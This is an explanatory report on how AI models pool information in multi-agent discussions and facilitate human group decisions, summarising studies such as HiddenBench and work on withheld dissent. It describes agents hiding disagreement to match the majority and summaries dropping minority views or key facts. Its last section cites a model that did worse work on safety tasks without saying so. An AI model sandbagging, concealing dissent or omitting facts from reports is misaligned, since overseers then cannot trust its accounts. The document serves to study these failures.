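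## AI systems as reviewers and as facilitators

An AI model may now process evidence of a danger before any person sees it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If one model runs a safety test and another writes up the results, the write-up could omit a detail such as a stolen password before anyone at the company reads about it. Developers could also use models to help human reviewers talk to each other, and two large experiments have tried this.

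### Whether groups of models pool what they know

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four copies of a model exchange messages to choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out West City, though neither does on its own.

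The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. When the facts were split among several agents, accuracy after discussion was 30.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 points below its score with complete information.

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people on three of the same tasks, scoring 73 per cent against their 60 when given all the facts. It was worse at pooling information, scoring 23 per cent after discussion against their 39 when the facts were scattered.

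To find out why, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarised the disclosed facts each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighed the evidence before voting | 80% | 73% |
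| Each agent disclosed everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so most of the loss happened because they didn't share them. By contrast, most of Faulmüller's human participants chose badly even when they had every fact. But this comparison may make the models look better than they are, because HiddenBench's private facts tend to rule an option out, whereas no single fact settles who would make the best professor.

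Adding more agents did not help. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups were tested on only five tasks. Telling one of four agents to argue against the others had mixed effects, as assigned dissent does among people. It roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

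### Agents that go along with the majority

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI agents do when they disagree with their group. In the main test, five agents on a hiring panel compare two candidates over three rounds. In each round, every agent publishes a recommendation and may disclose one private finding. The researchers also ask each agent for an answer that no other agent will see. They count dissent as withheld when an agent's last private answer differs from the majority's but its public recommendation repeats the majority's answer.

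Their theory uses three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability *c*. An agent that hides it also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability *a*. Agents that see open disagreement may reconsider, and *γ* is the rate at which this corrects answers minus the rate at which it spoils them. When nearly the whole team is wrong, the few agents with the right answer multiply each round by

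1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority grows only if *c*, the share of disagreements that agents hide, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 55 per cent. The correct minority then grows by 16 per cent a round if agents hide 40 per cent of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17 per cent if they hide 70 per cent.

Tests on nine models mostly fitted the theory. The further a team's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion. This held for the hiring task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear for a fourth set of questions. One remedy was to instruct agents to answer honestly and tell them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Agents then withheld less, and discussion helped more.

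When the researchers made agents state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini, an older model, gained more from discussion. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private. Models that reason at length before answering hid less of their dissent, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mainly disclosed evidence for their own choice. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful. A private answer may not reveal what a model "believes", and Mansuri and colleagues don't assume that it does.

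Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tried a more elaborate fix, using a controller program that has no access to the answer. It tracks how much the agents disagree, how often they repeat themselves and whether new evidence is coming out. It then prompts an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 26 per cent when agents simply took turns to 83 per cent with the best controller. Inviting quiet agents to contribute mattered most. The controller can also try several next steps and keep the one that works best, which nobody can do in a human meeting.

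Newer models do somewhat better without help, but not reliably. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, released in 2026, scored 43 per cent when agents took turns, but 95 per cent when given all the facts. In Li's tests, versions of GPT-5 working together did little better than the smaller, older GPT-4.1 Mini. Neither Li nor Mansuri tested Claude or any GPT-6 model, so their results may not apply to the models that now do much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

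### AI facilitators in human groups

Two preregistered experiments tested whether a language model can help people pool information. Both used hidden profiles and text chat. In each, the facilitator could read the conversation but not the participants' private facts.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First released | August 2025 | November 2026 |
| Sample | 281 groups, 1,475 people | 138 groups, 414 people |
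| Task | Choose a city to host a sporting event | Choose a candidate for a faculty job |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Information shared, compared with no facilitator | 2.9 more facts, out of 30 | 0.6 more private facts about the best candidate with public messages; no clear change with private ones |
| Correct decisions without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Correct decisions with an AI facilitator | 23% (difference could be chance) | 57% |

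In Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues' *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), GPT-4o facilitated group discussions by posting every 90 seconds, keeping a tally of pros and cons, and calling on people who had said little. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of its groups, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. In other groups, neither an untrained human facilitator nor a single message urging members to share clearly increased the number of facts mentioned or improved decisions.

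Groups with GPT-4o shared more facts but did not make better choices, because the extra facts were seldom enough to make the best city come out ahead. The researchers worked out what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members had mentioned. On that basis, 60 per cent of groups without help would have picked the best city, compared with 63 per cent of groups with GPT-4o.

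Groups also made poor use of the facts they had. With GPT-4o, at least 40 per cent of groups had heard enough to pick the best city by this count but picked another. Each member's own facts had favoured the same inferior city, and points about that city were nearly twice as strongly linked to the final choice as points about the best one. This looks like the bias in the earlier hidden-profile experiments, where people judged new facts by their first preference.

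*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a facilitator of group discussions. After new messages, GPT-5 rated the usefulness of summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member or arguing for a neglected option, and it intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately. With either version, 26 of 46 groups decided correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator.

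The better timing and the counterarguments may explain why this facilitator succeeded, but the task was also easier. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they could identify that candidate by counting. Each member's facts also favoured a different candidate, so groups began in disagreement, which helps people solve hidden profiles.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of that were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last doubter in groups where the other two members had already found the right answer. That would be less useful in a safety review, because the doubter may be the one who read the transcripts.

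### What an AI intermediary could add or spoil

Neither facilitator carried information from one person to another, though doing so might help the contractor most. An AI interviewer could talk to every tester separately, ask follow-up questions and pass on the answers without names. It could connect the contractor's password, the training engineer's reward scheme and the sales manager's customer. It could also read all 400 transcripts in full, which would help catch dangers that otherwise go unnoticed. Neither experiment tested these uses.

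The summary is likely to be the weak point. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views and also varied with the order of the opinions. Another model scored the summaries, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

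Facts can also disappear as models talk to each other. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts about ethical disputes and news stories, then tracked which important facts still appeared in anyone's messages after three rounds. GPT-4.1 agents dropped 54 to 73 per cent of them, depending on the topic and who could message whom. The newer Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 dropped 22 to 38 per cent. Over the same rounds, the agents came to agree more. The lost facts were still in the earlier messages, but an executive who read only the final round would not see them.

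Replacing facts with numbers can be just as harmful. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, had one agent read a customer's order and another read the product's specifications. The combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases when the agents passed on only their estimates of the chance that the product matched the order, and in all 60 when they passed on the specifications. This limits the earlier suggestion that testers report probabilities instead of verdicts. The training engineer and the sales manager would each report a low risk, and nobody could infer the danger from their numbers.

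A complete record would help only if it were accurate. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of medical and disaster-response tasks, planted false evidence among the agents' facts. The agents answered the immediate question correctly 64.7 per cent of the time but scored only 43.1 per cent for reconstructing a reliable shared record. They often got the answer right because the question didn't depend on the false facts, but a later decision might depend on them. Checking each claim against the original evidence improved the record for every model tested, so an AI-written report should probably link each claim to its transcript.

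Several AI reviewers might still miss these mistakes. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of missing the stolen password, five reviewers that err independently would all miss it about three times in 10,000, but five copies that err together would miss it one time in five. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) warns against treating the number of agents that state a fact as evidence for it when their sources are not independent. Doing so would repeat the earlier mistake of counting one reassuring test five times. Models may also withhold information, as people do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety tasks without saying so.

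Staff may also be wary of an intermediary that keeps a record of everything they tell it. One of Alsobay's participants said that GPT-4o's prompting felt "like it singled me out", and Córdova's participants preferred a facilitator whose messages everyone could see. These people were strangers hired for a single online task. A contractor waiting for a renewal has far more reason to worry about who can read the log, and might tell an AI interviewer less than they would tell a trusted colleague. A developer could keep the raw conversations away from managers and let testers correct the summary before passing it on, so that the contractor would at least find out if the password had been left out.
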